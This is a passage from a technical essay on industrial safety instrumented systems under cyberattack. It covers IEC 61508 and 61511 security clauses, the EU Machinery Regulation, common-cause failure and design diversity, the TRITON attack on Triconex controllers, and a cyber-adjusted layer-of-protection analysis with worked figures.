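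| IEC 61508-1:2010, 7.4.2.3 | should | Analyse security threats, if the hazard analysis finds such action reasonably foreseeable |
| IEC 61508-1:2010, 7.5.2.2 | should | Analyse vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements, if threats have come to light |
| IEC 61511-1:2016, 8.2.4 | shall | Assess the security risks to the SIS |
| IEC 61511-1:2016, 11.2.12 | shall | Design the SIS to have the necessary resilience against those risks |

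Under IEC 61508, the vessel's analysts must consider whether someone might overfill it on purpose or disable its stop. Only if they decide that this is reasonably foreseeable does the standard recommend the next two steps of security analysis, and even then it does not require them. The part on hardware does not mention security. The part on software tells makers to describe in the safety manual any security measures they have taken, but does not oblige them to take any.

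IEC 61511 goes further. The assessment under 8.2.4 must list the devices it covers, which may include the BPCS and anything else connected to the SIS. It must describe the threats, including intentional attacks on hardware and programs, and their possible consequences and likelihood. It must also cover every phase from design to maintenance, determine what further risk reduction the plant needs and record the measures taken. For the vessel, the assessment should include the engineering workstation and the data link, even if the reliability analyst left both outside the boundary of the safety function. According to a note to the clause, the plant's owner may be responsible for the assessment, because the supplier seldom has the necessary information about the site.

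Other clauses of IEC 61511 deal with access. Clause 11.7.3.2 requires access protection on the interface technicians use to change the program, the voting or the bypasses. Under 11.7.3.4, staff may enable write access only through a controlled process with measures such as authentication. Clause 11.8.6 restricts forcing, which means manually overriding a signal. Someone who forced the vessel's solenoid output to stay on would disable the stop without changing its program. The standard forbids forcing while the SIS is in service unless procedures and access security accompany it, and the system must announce the forcing or raise an alarm.

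The third edition of IEC 61508 makes the division of subjects more explicit. The first committee draft went out for comment in autumn 2022 (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). The scope of the 2025 voting draft requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, for all relevant phases of the system's life, but sets no other requirements for dealing with them. However, the copy of the draft scope that IEC circulated through BSI calls protective measures "essential" in every relevant phase once an assessment has found a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk. IEC's later catalogue summary of Part 1 omits this sentence, possibly only for brevity. The summary of Part 2, which covers hardware, contains the same exclusion of security requirements.

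As of December 2026, the clauses of the 2010 edition still apply. One listing of the voting draft gives 7 September 2026 as the new edition's publication date, but that cannot be right, because the final votes on Parts 1 and 2 closed only in November.

### Are these clauses enough?

In his chapter, Ladkin thinks the measures in the two standards would not eliminate any of the weaknesses that Chatham House, a London research institute, reported from civil nuclear plants in 2015. Operators charged phones and tablets from USB ports in control rooms. Networks had undocumented internet connections. Off-the-shelf devices kept their factory passwords, and software updates occasionally contained malware.

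Ladkin's case against IEC 61508 is strong. The standard requires analyses and a description in a manual, and a project could produce all of them and still leave the factory passwords in place. IEC 61511 is harder to fault on this ground. Ladkin objects that it requires access control without indicating who should have access. A plant might give access to its security guards, who patrol in pairs so that each can watch the other, but at a keyboard the second guard cannot necessarily see what the first is typing. However, clause 11.2.12 requires resilience against every risk that the assessment has identified. A competent assessor would find a factory password, and the design would then have to deal with it. The clause is weakest against risks the assessor overlooks, such as the message bug.

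More detailed clauses would help with phones and passwords. But as BSI describes, an owner who follows a detailed standard exactly accepts the residual risk that its writers implicitly chose, based on their own assumptions about threats and system architecture. Those assumptions may not fit the plant, and they go out of date.

Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that security belongs in separate standards. IEC 61508 refers readers to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. IEC TR 63069, a technical report titled *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC, 2019), gives guidance on applying the two together. Similarly, IEC 62061 (IEC, 2021), which covers the safety of machine control systems, leaves specific security measures to IEC TR 63074. BSI's reading list includes IEC TS 63074, a 2023 technical specification on the security aspects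 of those systems.

This division is reasonable because the maker of a safety controller cannot know who might attack each plant that buys it. Security staff also have to respond quickly to new vulnerabilities, whereas each change to a safety program requires new checks. Separate standards let a plant keep updating its outer defences without altering the certified program behind them.

BSI's guide challenges this last idea. It concludes that engineers cannot effectively build a static safety system inside an adaptive security shield, because continuing security also restricts how they may design the safety system. The guide also warns that each team tends to assume the other has done its work perfectly. On the vessel, the safety engineers might leave the message bug alone because the security team guards the data link, while the security team might give the link a low priority because the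 stop has a SIL 2 certificate. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, but together they leave the vessel with a weakly guarded link and no further defence. The guide adds that a safety sign-off does not include a security sign-off unless security specialists took part.

These criticisms come from people close to the standards' drafters. A panel from the British committee for measurement and control wrote the guide, and one of that committee's subcommittees provides the United Kingdom's input to IEC 61508 and IEC 61511.

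The two sides are closer than they first appear. Ladkin himself proposes supplementary guidance outside the two standards, and he cites detailed advice that the HSE issued in 2017. They still disagree about whether a safety claim should depend on such guidance. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 refers to IEC 62443 only in notes, which are not binding, so a project can conform to IEC 61508 without applying IEC 62443. IEC 61511 closes part of this gap by making resilience a design requirement, and IEC 61508 could do the same without listing any technical measures.

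### The European rule for machinery

European law will soon require machinery to be protected against attackers. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the European Union. Under section 1.2.1 of its Annex III, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, control systems must withstand operating stresses and external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous ...".

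The same section deals with hardware faults, logic errors and human errors in separate points. The law therefore groups malicious attempts with the stresses a machine has to withstand, and it does not require a rate. "Foreseeable" is open to dispute, as it is in IEC 61508, but once an attempt is foreseeable, the designer has to do more than analyse it.

Under the requirement about malicious attempts, the maker of the machine with the rotating blade and hinged cover would have to consider someone forging the signal that the cover is closed. Another sentence in the section forbids anything that prevents the machine from stopping after a stop command, but this would not help by itself, because the forged signal keeps that command from being issued. If the machine has a wireless control, a lost connection must not create a hazard either, which is relevant to jamming.

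Section 1.1.9 adds a requirement that makers identify the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. This evidence could help an investigator establish whether a frozen output came from a bug or an intruder, provided the intruder could not alter the evidence.

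The regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. A 2026 amendment concerns how the regulation fits with the Union's AI Act. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked for more time on cybersecurity, with a postponement to 11 December 2027 to match the Union's Cyber Resilience Act. They complained that the requirements were unclear and that supporting standards would arrive too late.

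The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, record that the Commission foresaw no delay. They give October 2026 as the target for publishing EN 50742, the European standard on protection against corruption. *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, in the trade publication Interempresas, likewise says that the duties to identify safety software and record interventions in it start on 20 January 2027. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the Commission expects makers to show that the certified machines meet any new cybersecurity requirements that apply.

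## Do redundant channels still fail independently?

The second of the six premises is that channels fail independently, except for the fraction of failures represented by β. Under this premise, the three voted transmitters on the example vessel have a PFD about fifteen times lower than a single transmitter would. The owner gets that improvement by adding two more copies of the same instrument, and loses it if the copies fail together.

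### Independence, separation and diversity

Engineers use the word "independent" for several different things. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recall that early writers on fault-tolerant software had "independent" teams write "independent" versions of a program, in the hope that these would fail "independently". Only the last use has an exact definition. Two channels, A and B, are statistically independent in their failures if

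P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

so that news of one failure tells an engineer nothing about the other. Physical separation concerns the layout of the plant: each channel has its own cable, cabinet and power supply. Diversity concerns design: the channels do the same job with different software, different measuring principles or parts from different makers.

A plant can have independence, separation or diversity without the other two. Two identical transmitters side by side have neither separation nor diversity, yet their failures from wear are close to independent. A radar gauge and a pressure gauge are diverse, but a fire in a cabinet they share will destroy both. Identical transmitters at opposite ends of the vessel are separate, but a bug in their common software can disable both when the level moves in a way the programmer did not foresee.

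Shared software has caused redundant channels to fail together without any attacker. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei on 14 June 2020. The aircraft's three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, and the crew lost the ground spoilers, the thrust reversers and the automatic brakes. They braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known case.

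Identical copies of software sometimes fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. This arrangement tolerated 82 per cent of the failures caused by software, because many of them required a particular internal state and the two machines were seldom in the same state at once. However, an intruder who can repeat the triggering message has many chances to reach each copy when it is in a state that makes it fail.

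### One method for three transmitters

The vessel's β of 5 per cent reflects accidental causes such as frost and careless calibration. An intruder who has learned to disable one transmitter could probably disable all of them if they are the same model with the same settings, and β does not account for this.

Suppose technicians can rescale the vessel's three transmitters with a handheld device, and all three accept the same maintenance password. Anyone with the device and the password can make a transmitter show a full vessel as half full. An intruder has to do this to two of the three transmitters, and rescaling the second adds perhaps a minute to the attack.

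Raising β to 100 per cent would correctly treat the three transmitters as one. The common-cause term would then be λT/2, or 4.4×10⁻³, the same as for a single transmitter. But λ is still the rate at which electronics wear out. During an attack, if a method that works on one transmitter works on all three, the probability that the group fails is a, the probability that the intruder's method works.

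If an intruder instead had to defeat each of the three transmitters separately, with the same chance a each time and learning nothing from one that helped with the next, the probability of defeating at least two would be 3a² − 2a³.

| Chance of defeating one transmitter | Group fails: three separate attempts | Group fails: one method for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 10% |
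| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% |

Voting helps a great deal when separate attempts are unlikely to succeed, but not at all when one method works on all three transmitters. The last row shows the less familiar result that voting is slightly worse than a single transmitter against an intruder who usually succeeds, because the intruder can fail once in three attempts and still defeat the vote.

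The column that applies depends on the attack as much as on the equipment. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's root name servers, thirteen sites that direct traffic for the whole network, any one of which can in principle carry the load. Physically damaging all the sites takes close to thirteen times the effort of damaging one, and so does guessing a well-chosen password at each site. But if all the servers share a hidden defect, an attacker can compromise them all with little more effort than compromising one. In the worst case, a single compromised server can corrupt the rest, so each additional server gives the attacker another way in.

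The vessel example includes each of these cases. An intruder who taps the transmitter cables has to work on each cable separately. The shared password is the common defect. The engineering workstation is the single point from which an intruder can make all three readings irrelevant.

### Software from separate teams

The natural remedy for the problems of identical channels is to make the channels different, but research on accidental software faults gives some reason for caution about how much this helps.

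In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Diversity still helped. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the possible 2oo3 groups of these versions were on average ten times as reliable as the single versions, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

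Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains the coincidences. Each demand x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program chosen at random from all those a team might have written will fail on it. If two teams work without any contact, both programs fail on a given demand with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which demand will come next, though, so the engineer has to average over all of them:

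P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second, the variance of the difficulty, is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally hard. When one program fails, the demand was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed as well. This can happen even if the teams did not copy each other or share a textbook.

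Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible demands. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of demands. If two such programs failed independently, a pair would fail on 0.0034 per cent. The model gives 0.37 per cent, which is 110 times higher and not much below the figure for a single program.

All of these figures are averages over the demands that ordinary operation produces, but an attacker who can influence the demand can make harder ones more likely. The hardest demand in the example occurs 0.45 per cent of the time and has a difficulty of 0.7. If an attacker could produce it, the pair would fail with probability 0.7², or 49 per cent. If the attacker also had copies of the two actual programs and found a demand on which both fail, producing that demand would make the pair certain to fail.

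Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the demands that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair is more reliable than if its programs failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming this in a real application. They do expect a pair in which either program can trigger the stop to be more reliable with different methods than with a single method, if the individual programs are equally reliable. This does not carry over to a 2oo3 group such as the vessel's transmitters, because one can construct cases in which three different methods give a less reliable group than one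 method used three times.

### Diversity against an attacker with a choice of methods

Littlewood and Strigini argue that these models also apply to security, and that a designer can do better than independence. They describe "tailored diversity", in which the designer knows where the first channel is weak and picks a second that is strong there.

Suppose the vessel had two complete stop channels, either of which could close the feed, and that half of all attacks came over the network and half were physical. The first channel fails in 18 per cent of network attacks and 2 per cent of physical ones. The second has the opposite pattern, so each fails in 10 per cent of attacks overall. If the channels fail independently for a given attack method, the probability that both fail is 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36 per cent, whichever method the intruder uses. If they failed independently across all attacks,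 it would be 1 per cent. Two channels that shared the weakness to network attacks would fail together in 1.6 per cent of attacks, and in 3.2 per cent once intruders learned to use only network attacks.

This is a strong argument for tailored diversity, partly because the 0.36 per cent does not depend on guessing the mix of attacks correctly. But the formula assumes that an attack uses the same method on both channels. A better-prepared intruder could attack the first channel over the network and the second by hand. Each channel then faces the method it resists least, and the probability returns to 0.18 × 0.18, or 3.2 per cent. The owner still gains something, because the intruder now needs two methods and two kinds of access.

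Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, regards such combinations as the logical way to attack a safety design. Safety analysts often use the single-failure criterion, which requires that no single component's failure lead to unacceptable consequences. Langner complains that many analysts go no further and treat several simultaneous failures as too unlikely to study because nobody has seen them. An attacker therefore has a reason to manipulate several components as part of one plan, to break the analysts' assumptions. Langner calls the result "coordinated malfunction".

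Langner's complaint is somewhat unfair to the standards described so far, since the beta factor exists because several channels can fail together. But it does apply to analysts who account for shared failures by multiplying by a small number and analyze them no further. Langner also thinks that extending the analysis would not be particularly difficult. That claim needs more support than he gives it, because his company sells a product for the purpose and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components.

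Another way to measure diversity is to count the different exploits an attacker needs to compromise every vulnerable program. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) does this in simulation. In a case with ten implementations of each program, the count falls as the vulnerabilities in those implementations become more correlated. The vessel's owner therefore needs to know what two brands of transmitter have in common inside, because one exploit may work on both if their makers bought the same communications software.

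### Two channels attacked at once

The attack considered so far is a single event. Intruders may also alter a channel and leave it altered, which has a lasting effect like that of a hidden hardware fault. Popov (2017) modelled this in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* for the 1-out-of-2 software common in industrial protection systems.

A failure region is a set of demands on which a channel will fail. Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems* that a two-channel system fails only where the failure regions of both channels overlap. In Popov's later model, a successful attack adds new failure regions to the software. Maintenance staff remove them by patching the software or by periodic "cleansing", which restores it to a known clean state. If intruders attack the channels independently, one channel is often clean while the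 other is compromised, but if they synchronise their attacks, the system's reliability may be more than ten times worse. Popov calls the findings unsurprising but thinks they show how much the choice of adversary model matters.

The sawtooth from the proof-test calculation shows how such a factor can arise. Suppose the vessel has two safety controllers, either of which can close the valve, and each is successfully attacked once a year on average. An attack disables a controller completely until staff restore both to a clean state at the end of the month. Here λ is the rate of successful attacks rather than wear failures, so λT is one twelfth. If the attacks are independent, both controllers are disabled for about (λT)²/3 of the time, or 0.23 per cent. If the attacks are synchronised, this rises to about λT/2, or 4.2 per cent, which is 18 times as long.

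With weekly cleansing, the two figures fall to 0.012 and 0.96 per cent, so the factor rises to 78. More frequent cleansing helps against both kinds of attack, but the benefit is proportional for synchronised attacks and squared for independent ones. These attack rates are invented, and an intruder who returns an hour after each cleansing would do much better than either figure suggests.

A larger simulation shows the same pattern. *Quantitative Evaluation of the Efficacy of Defence-in-Depth in Critical Infrastructures* (Netkachov, Popov and Salako, 2019) describes a simulated power grid with 19 generators, 19 loads and 32 substations. Protection devices disconnect a line, generator or load when it carries too much power. The researchers compared ordinary devices with two-channel devices of diverse design, which fail only when both channels have failed. A successful attack multiplied a channel's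 failure rate by a thousand, and periodic inspections restored every compromised device. They simulated ten years of operation about 300 times for each case and recorded the power delivered as a percentage of the maximum.

| Weekly attacks on all devices | One channel | Two channels, independent attacks | Two channels, synchronised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 79.12 | 94.43 | 89.30 |
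| Yearly inspections | 92.26 | 98.01 | 95.60 |
| Monthly inspections | 97.72 | 98.43 | 98.10 |

Without attacks, the grid delivered 98.45 per cent whether its devices had one channel or two. The second channel gave no measurable protection against accidents, because the devices failed only about once in ten years, but it did help against attackers. Compared with that baseline, synchronised attacks reduced delivered power about twice as much as independent ones when nobody inspected the devices, and more than six times as much with yearly inspections. With monthly inspections, independent attacks caused almost no loss, while synchronised attacks still reduced delivery by a third of a percentage point.

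Two features of the simulation limit how far its results apply to a stop channel. First, a failed device in this grid disconnects equipment that should have stayed connected, so the losses come from needless stops rather than suppressed ones. Second, a compromised channel still fails at a random moment, which is probably why two channels did better than one even under synchronised attack. After an intruder had compromised both, they usually failed at different times. An intruder who could make both fail on command would remove that benefit.

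### The attack on the Triconex controllers

In 2017, intruders used malware that investigators named TRITON against Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A Triconex controller has three main processors that run the same logic and vote on the result, which protects against one of them breaking. But engineers can load that logic onto all three processors from one workstation, so someone with access to the workstation can attack all three together.

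The intruders took control of such a workstation and used it to alter the software in the controllers. A comparison between the processors then failed in some of the controllers. These went to their safe state, as designed, and the process shut down. The owner called in investigators, who found the intrusion.

One can read this as redundancy helping to detect an intruder. The comparison found something that should not have been there, the plant stopped safely, and the shutdown led to the discovery of the intrusion. A single-processor controller would have had nothing to compare, so the altered software might have stayed in place.

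On the other reading, redundancy caught only the intruders' mistake. Comparing processors shows only whether they agree, so it would have found nothing if the intruders had made their change correctly and identically on all three. FireEye, the security company that published the first detailed account in December 2017, thought the intruders had probably shut the plant down by accident.

FireEye also inferred that the intruders were building the ability to cause physical damage, not just a shutdown. They already had enough access to halt the process by simpler means, yet they repeatedly tried to get working code into the safety controllers. If they had disabled the safety function while everything appeared normal, the process would not have stopped automatically in a later emergency. American prosecutors made a similar allegation in an indictment unsealed in 2022. No such emergency occurred,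 so the intruders' aim can only be inferred from their actions. They may have wanted only to hold the capability in reserve.

The second reading describes the mechanism better. The comparison checks only whether the three processors agree, and it happened to work because the intruders' change made them disagree. But the first reading has some merit, because the intruders had to produce code that behaved identically on all three processors in a running plant, and they were detected before they managed it. This is easier for an intruder who can obtain the same model of controller and practise on it, so owners cannot count on the next group making the same error.

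### What a majority vote can guarantee

Supporters of voting can defend it without relying on failure rates. Computer scientists distinguish a crash failure, in which a component stops, from a Byzantine failure, in which it may do anything, including sending whatever values an attacker chooses. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) lists both among the standard models for systems that must keep working after an intrusion.

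Suppose that f channels suffer Byzantine failures and a trustworthy voter takes the majority of 2f + 1 channels. The f + 1 working channels outnumber the others, so if they agree, the result is correct whatever the others send. The vessel's three transmitters tolerate one such failure. An intruder with complete control of one transmitter can neither close the valve on a half-full vessel nor hold it open on a full one. (For a moment, as the level passes the trip setting, the two honest transmitters may disagree, and the intruder then has the casting vote.)

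This is a better guarantee against an attacker than the PFD calculation provides. It holds regardless of how often transmitters fail and does not assume that they fail independently.

A system needs more channels if it has no trustworthy voter and the channels have to agree among themselves. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signatures, agreement in the presence of f Byzantine failures takes at least 3f + 1 participants, so tolerating one failure takes four. With only three controllers, A could send B a level of 95 per cent and send C a level of 50. When B and C compare values, C reports that A sent 50, and B cannot tell whether A sent different values or C is misreporting what A sent. A fourth controller gives B another report, so B can take a majority. Three controllers would be enough if they used signatures that nobody could forge, because C could show B the message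 that A had signed.

Both results allow a failed channel to behave in any way, but they limit how many channels can fail. The usual defence of this limit is economic. For example, *Secure Synchronization of Heterogeneous Pulse-Coupled Oscillators* (2024), a paper on networks of devices that keep time by exchanging pulses, calls the limit reasonable because an adversary usually has limited resources and can manipulate only a limited number of nodes.

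The assumption that channels fail independently is sound for attacks that need separate work on each channel. An intruder who has to tap cables in three parts of a guarded plant may well manage one but not two. The assumption fails when the three transmitters share a maintenance password, because the intruder can then control either none of them or all three. Adding more transmitters of the same kind would not help. Seven could in theory tolerate three Byzantine failures, but the password would give access to all seven. The owner therefore has to justify the claim that an attacker who controls one channel still has most of the work of controlling the next left to do. A transmitter's failure history is irrelevant to that claim.

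The voter also has to be trustworthy. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* describes a hybrid model in which most components may behave arbitrarily, but each contains a trusted part that can fail only by crashing. On the vessel, the trusted part would have to be the safety controller, since it counts the transmitters' votes. But the engineering workstation can rewrite the controller's program, and could still do so if the controller had three processors and the workstation loaded all three. The guarantee about a forged transmitter therefore holds only while no intruder can use the workstation.

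## When the attacker also causes the emergency

An intruder at the engineering workstation can hold the example vessel's shut-off valve open, but the vessel overfills only if the level also rises. The intruder could wait for the control valve to stick, but one who also controls the BPCS can open the feed at any time. Such an intruder could load the altered program on Monday, confirm on Tuesday that the solenoid will stay energised at any liquid level, and open the feed on Wednesday night.

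This sequence contradicts two of the six premises. The stop's failure is no longer independent of the demand, because the same person causes both. The protection layers also no longer fail independently of each other, because the intruder picks a night when every layer they can reach is already out of action.

### The chance of failure given a demand

The reliability argument found the number of overfills by multiplying the demand frequency by the average PFD. The exact relation is slightly different:

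hazardous events a year = demands a year × P(stop has failed | demand)

The bar means "given". IEC 61508 defines the average PFD as a mean unavailability, which is the share of time during which the stop could not act. The two probabilities are related as follows:

P(stop has failed | demand) = PFD × (demand rate while the stop is failed ÷ average demand rate)

If demands arrive at the same rate whether or not the stop works, the ratio is 1 and the PFD can replace the conditional probability. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* lists the hazardous event frequency as a separate measure from the PFD.

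The ratio can also move away from 1 without an attacker. A cold snap might freeze the transmitters' sensing lines and make the control valve stick in the same week. A note in IEC 61508 includes failures that the demand itself causes, such as a valve stem snapping under the force of the spring. Demands can also help, because each one exercises the stop and may reveal a hidden fault. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* derives an approximation for the average PFD that accounts for this benefit. For the example vessel, with a test every year and a demand every ten years, the benefit is small.

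An attack moves the ratio much further. Suppose that plants like this one suffer one coordinated attack per 1,000 plant-years, in which an intruder tries to disable the stop and then opens the feed, and that half of these attacks succeed. Both figures are invented. The attacks add

0.001 × 0.5 = 5×10⁻⁴ overfills a year

to the 3.0×10⁻⁵ that random transmitter failures cause. The vessel now overfills about once in 1,900 years instead of once in 33,000. Attacks account for only one demand in 101, yet the probability of failure given a demand has risen from 3.0×10⁻⁴ to 5.2×10⁻³.

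If each successful attack disables the stop for one day, the lost time is 1.4×10⁻⁶ of the plant's life, which raises the average PFD by less than 0.5%. An analyst who multiplied that increase by the usual 0.1 demands a year would add 1.4×10⁻⁷ overfills a year. The true addition is 3,650 times larger, because the demand rate on that day is one a day rather than one in ten years. This error occurs whenever someone times the demand to coincide with the failure, however rare attacks are.

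These figures leave out the vessel's single shut-off valve. When it is included, random failures cause about 9.5×10⁻⁴ overfills a year, and the invented attacks add roughly half as much again. A second valve, with the same β of 5 per cent, would cut the random figure elevenfold to about 9×10⁻⁵, but the total, including attacks, would fall only from 1.45×10⁻³ to 5.9×10⁻⁴. The second valve is still worth buying, but after that, perfect hardware could remove only the remaining 9×10⁻⁵.

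### Layers that one intruder can reach

In LOPA, crediting an operator who closes the feed by hand after a separate alarm lowers the random figure from 3.0×10⁻⁵ to 3.0×10⁻⁶. That credit depends on the alarm being separate from the BPCS. If the alarm sounds through the BPCS screens, an intruder in the BPCS can keep it silent and show a steady level while the vessel fills. The attack figure then stays at 5×10⁻⁴, about 170 times the random one. Each added layer that works against accidents but not against this intruder increases this ratio.

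Bridges, Dowell and Massello, who devised LOPA, call independence the method's most important rule in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026). If the layers are not independent, they say, analysts must use fault trees or event trees instead of LOPA, because these can represent a shared cause. Under their rules, analysts may not credit the same work group twice in one scenario, and if the BPCS causes the event, they may not credit a copy of the safety function running in the BPCS.

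They also describe companies that break the rule to get a lower calculated failure probability. The analyst treats a safety function with two sensors, one logic solver and two valves as two functions with one sensor and one valve each, then multiplies their failure probabilities. With the example vessel's failure rates, this gives 1.8×10⁻⁴, leaving aside the controller. The correct treatment, with a β of 5 per cent for both pairs, gives 8.2×10⁻⁴, more than four times as high. The division does not hinder an intruder, because altering one program in the shared logic solver defeats both "functions".

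Protection layers without electronics also have shared causes, though different people can exploit them. A pressure relief valve often has a hand-operated isolation valve beside it so that a crew can remove it for testing. In company studies reported by Bridges and his co-authors, the relief valve failed with a probability of 0.001 to 0.02, and the isolation valve had been left shut with a probability of 0.01 to 0.04, despite a tag marking it as sealed open. The committee that wrote the industry's guidelines on protection layers therefore set the PFD of such an arrangement at 0.1 until a site proves that its own is lower. The isolation valve can't be turned over a network, but an insider can turn it by hand in a minute without changing how the tag looks.

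Bridges and colleagues include more in a protection layer than the SIS standards do. They say the standards calculate a SIL from the instrumented parts alone and omit the specific human errors of leaving a function in bypass or miscalibrating several sensors. They think these errors can reduce a function rated SIL 3 on paper to SIL 1 in the plant. An intruder who wants to disable the stop is likely to use the same bypass, so a calculation that omits the human error also omits the attack.

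### Putting attacks into the LOPA equation

Fault trees are one solution. Another is to keep LOPA but replace the product of the dependent layers' failure probabilities with their joint failure probability. *A Modified Layer of Protection Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2019) identified the mathematical assumptions of LOPA that attacks violate. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) presented the fuller method, which Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2022) later published in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability*.

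The method assumes an ordinary arrangement in which the BPCS and the SIS exchange data over the control network. An intruder can reach the SIS directly, from any computer on that network or by tampering with the traffic between the two systems. The alternative is to take over the BPCS first and cross the link from there. The crossing may be the easier route into a well-defended SIS, because the SIS trusts the BPCS. Four probabilities describe the possibilities:

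- *s*: a direct attack on the SIS succeeds
- *b*: an attack on the BPCS succeeds
- *x*: an intruder who holds the BPCS crosses to the SIS
- *y*: an intruder who holds the SIS crosses to the BPCS

Success here means stopping the system from doing its job against one particular hazard. Theft of data does not count. Basic probability then gives the chance that the intruder compromises each system, and both:

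C_S = *s* + *bx* − *sbx*

C_B = *b* + *sy* − *sby*

J = *b*(*s* + *x*) + *sy* − *bs*(*x* + *y*)

Without the link, *x* and *y* would be zero and J would equal *bs*, as independence requires. In the method's worked example, *b* is 0.033, *y* is 0.2813, and the designers aim for an *s* of 0.003 and an *x* of 0.0426. With these values, the intruder has a 0.44 per cent chance of compromising the SIS and a 3.4 per cent chance of compromising the BPCS. Multiplying the two gives a 0.015 per cent chance of compromising both, but the correct figure is 0.23 per cent, nearly 16 times higher.

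Each system can also fail physically. Writing p_S and p_B for the probabilities of physical failure, the chance that both systems are out of action is

P(both fail) = J(1 − p_S)(1 − p_B) + C_S·p_B + C_B·p_S + (1 − C_S − C_B)·p_S·p_B

This probability multiplies the frequency of every event against which both systems protect. When the BPCS itself breaks down, only the SIS is left, and the probability that the SIS fails is used alone. The sum must not exceed T, the frequency of accidents that the owner tolerates. Solving for p_S gives a limit on how often the SIS hardware may fail:

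p_S ≤ [T − g₁*s* − g₂*x*(1 − *s*)] ÷ [(1 − *s*)(g₃ − g₂*x*)]

The three constants are accident frequencies. The first, g₁, is how often the accident would happen if a direct attack always kept the SIS disabled. The second, g₂, is the accident frequency with both systems down, multiplied by *b*. The third, g₃, is how often the accident would happen if nobody attacked the SIS but its hardware never worked.

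### The reactor example

The worked example comes from a testbed at Qatar University, where a real control system runs a simulated chemical reactor. The hazard is an overflow, as on the example vessel. The safety function consists of a level transmitter, a safety controller and a shut-down valve on the inlet, and the owner tolerates one harmful overflow in a million years. The other layers are a dike around the tank, which fails one time in 100, and three that each fail one time in ten: operators who can isolate the reactor by hand, a written procedure that applies to two of the events, and the BPCS, which counts as a layer only if it did not cause the event.

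| Triggering event | Times a year | Chance that the other layers fail | Overflows a year without the SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in the inlet flow | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Blockage downstream | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Misaligned hand valves | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Breakdown of the BPCS | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Attack on the BPCS | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

The last column adds up to 1.13×10⁻⁴. Classical LOPA divides this by the tolerable 10⁻⁶ and asks for a risk reduction factor of 113. The requirement grows once attacks can succeed:

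| Security of the SIS | Required RRF |
|---|---|
| Classical LOPA, no successful attacks | 113 |
| Nobody can compromise the SIS | 117 |
| *s* = 0.003, *x* = 0.0426 | 500 |
| *s* = 0.004, *x* = 0.03 | about 650 |
| *s* = 0.0067 or more | none is enough |

Even a perfectly secured SIS needs slightly more than 113, because an intruder can still disable the BPCS and leave the SIS to handle events alone. In this example, the designers' target is 500 and they choose hardware that achieves 600, but a security assessment of the finished design finds an *s* of 0.004 and an *x* of 0.03. Those values raise the requirement to 650, so the design fails even though no component has become less reliable.

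The paper contains several errors that do not change these results. Its parameter table gives 0.01 for both the frequency of BPCS breakdowns and the probability that the BPCS fails, but both values must be 0.1 to match the LOPA sheet and produce the 113. In the row for attacks, the sheet gives 1 for the BPCS layer, which must also be 0.1 to produce the 113. The stated error of classical LOPA at the design point is 378 but should be 387 (500 minus 113). The paper also gives 643 for the requirement that is about 650 in the table above, so the final design, with an RRF of 650, has no margin.

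### Why better hardware stops helping

If an intruder kept the SIS disabled all the time, this reactor would overflow harmfully about 1.49×10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 6,700 years, because the dike and the operators would still prevent most accidents. The owner tolerates one such overflow in a million years. An intruder may therefore control the SIS on at most one demand in 149 (0.67 per cent). Above that, there would be too many accidents even if the SIS hardware never failed. In the formula, the upper limit on p_S falls to zero at this point and is negative beyond it.

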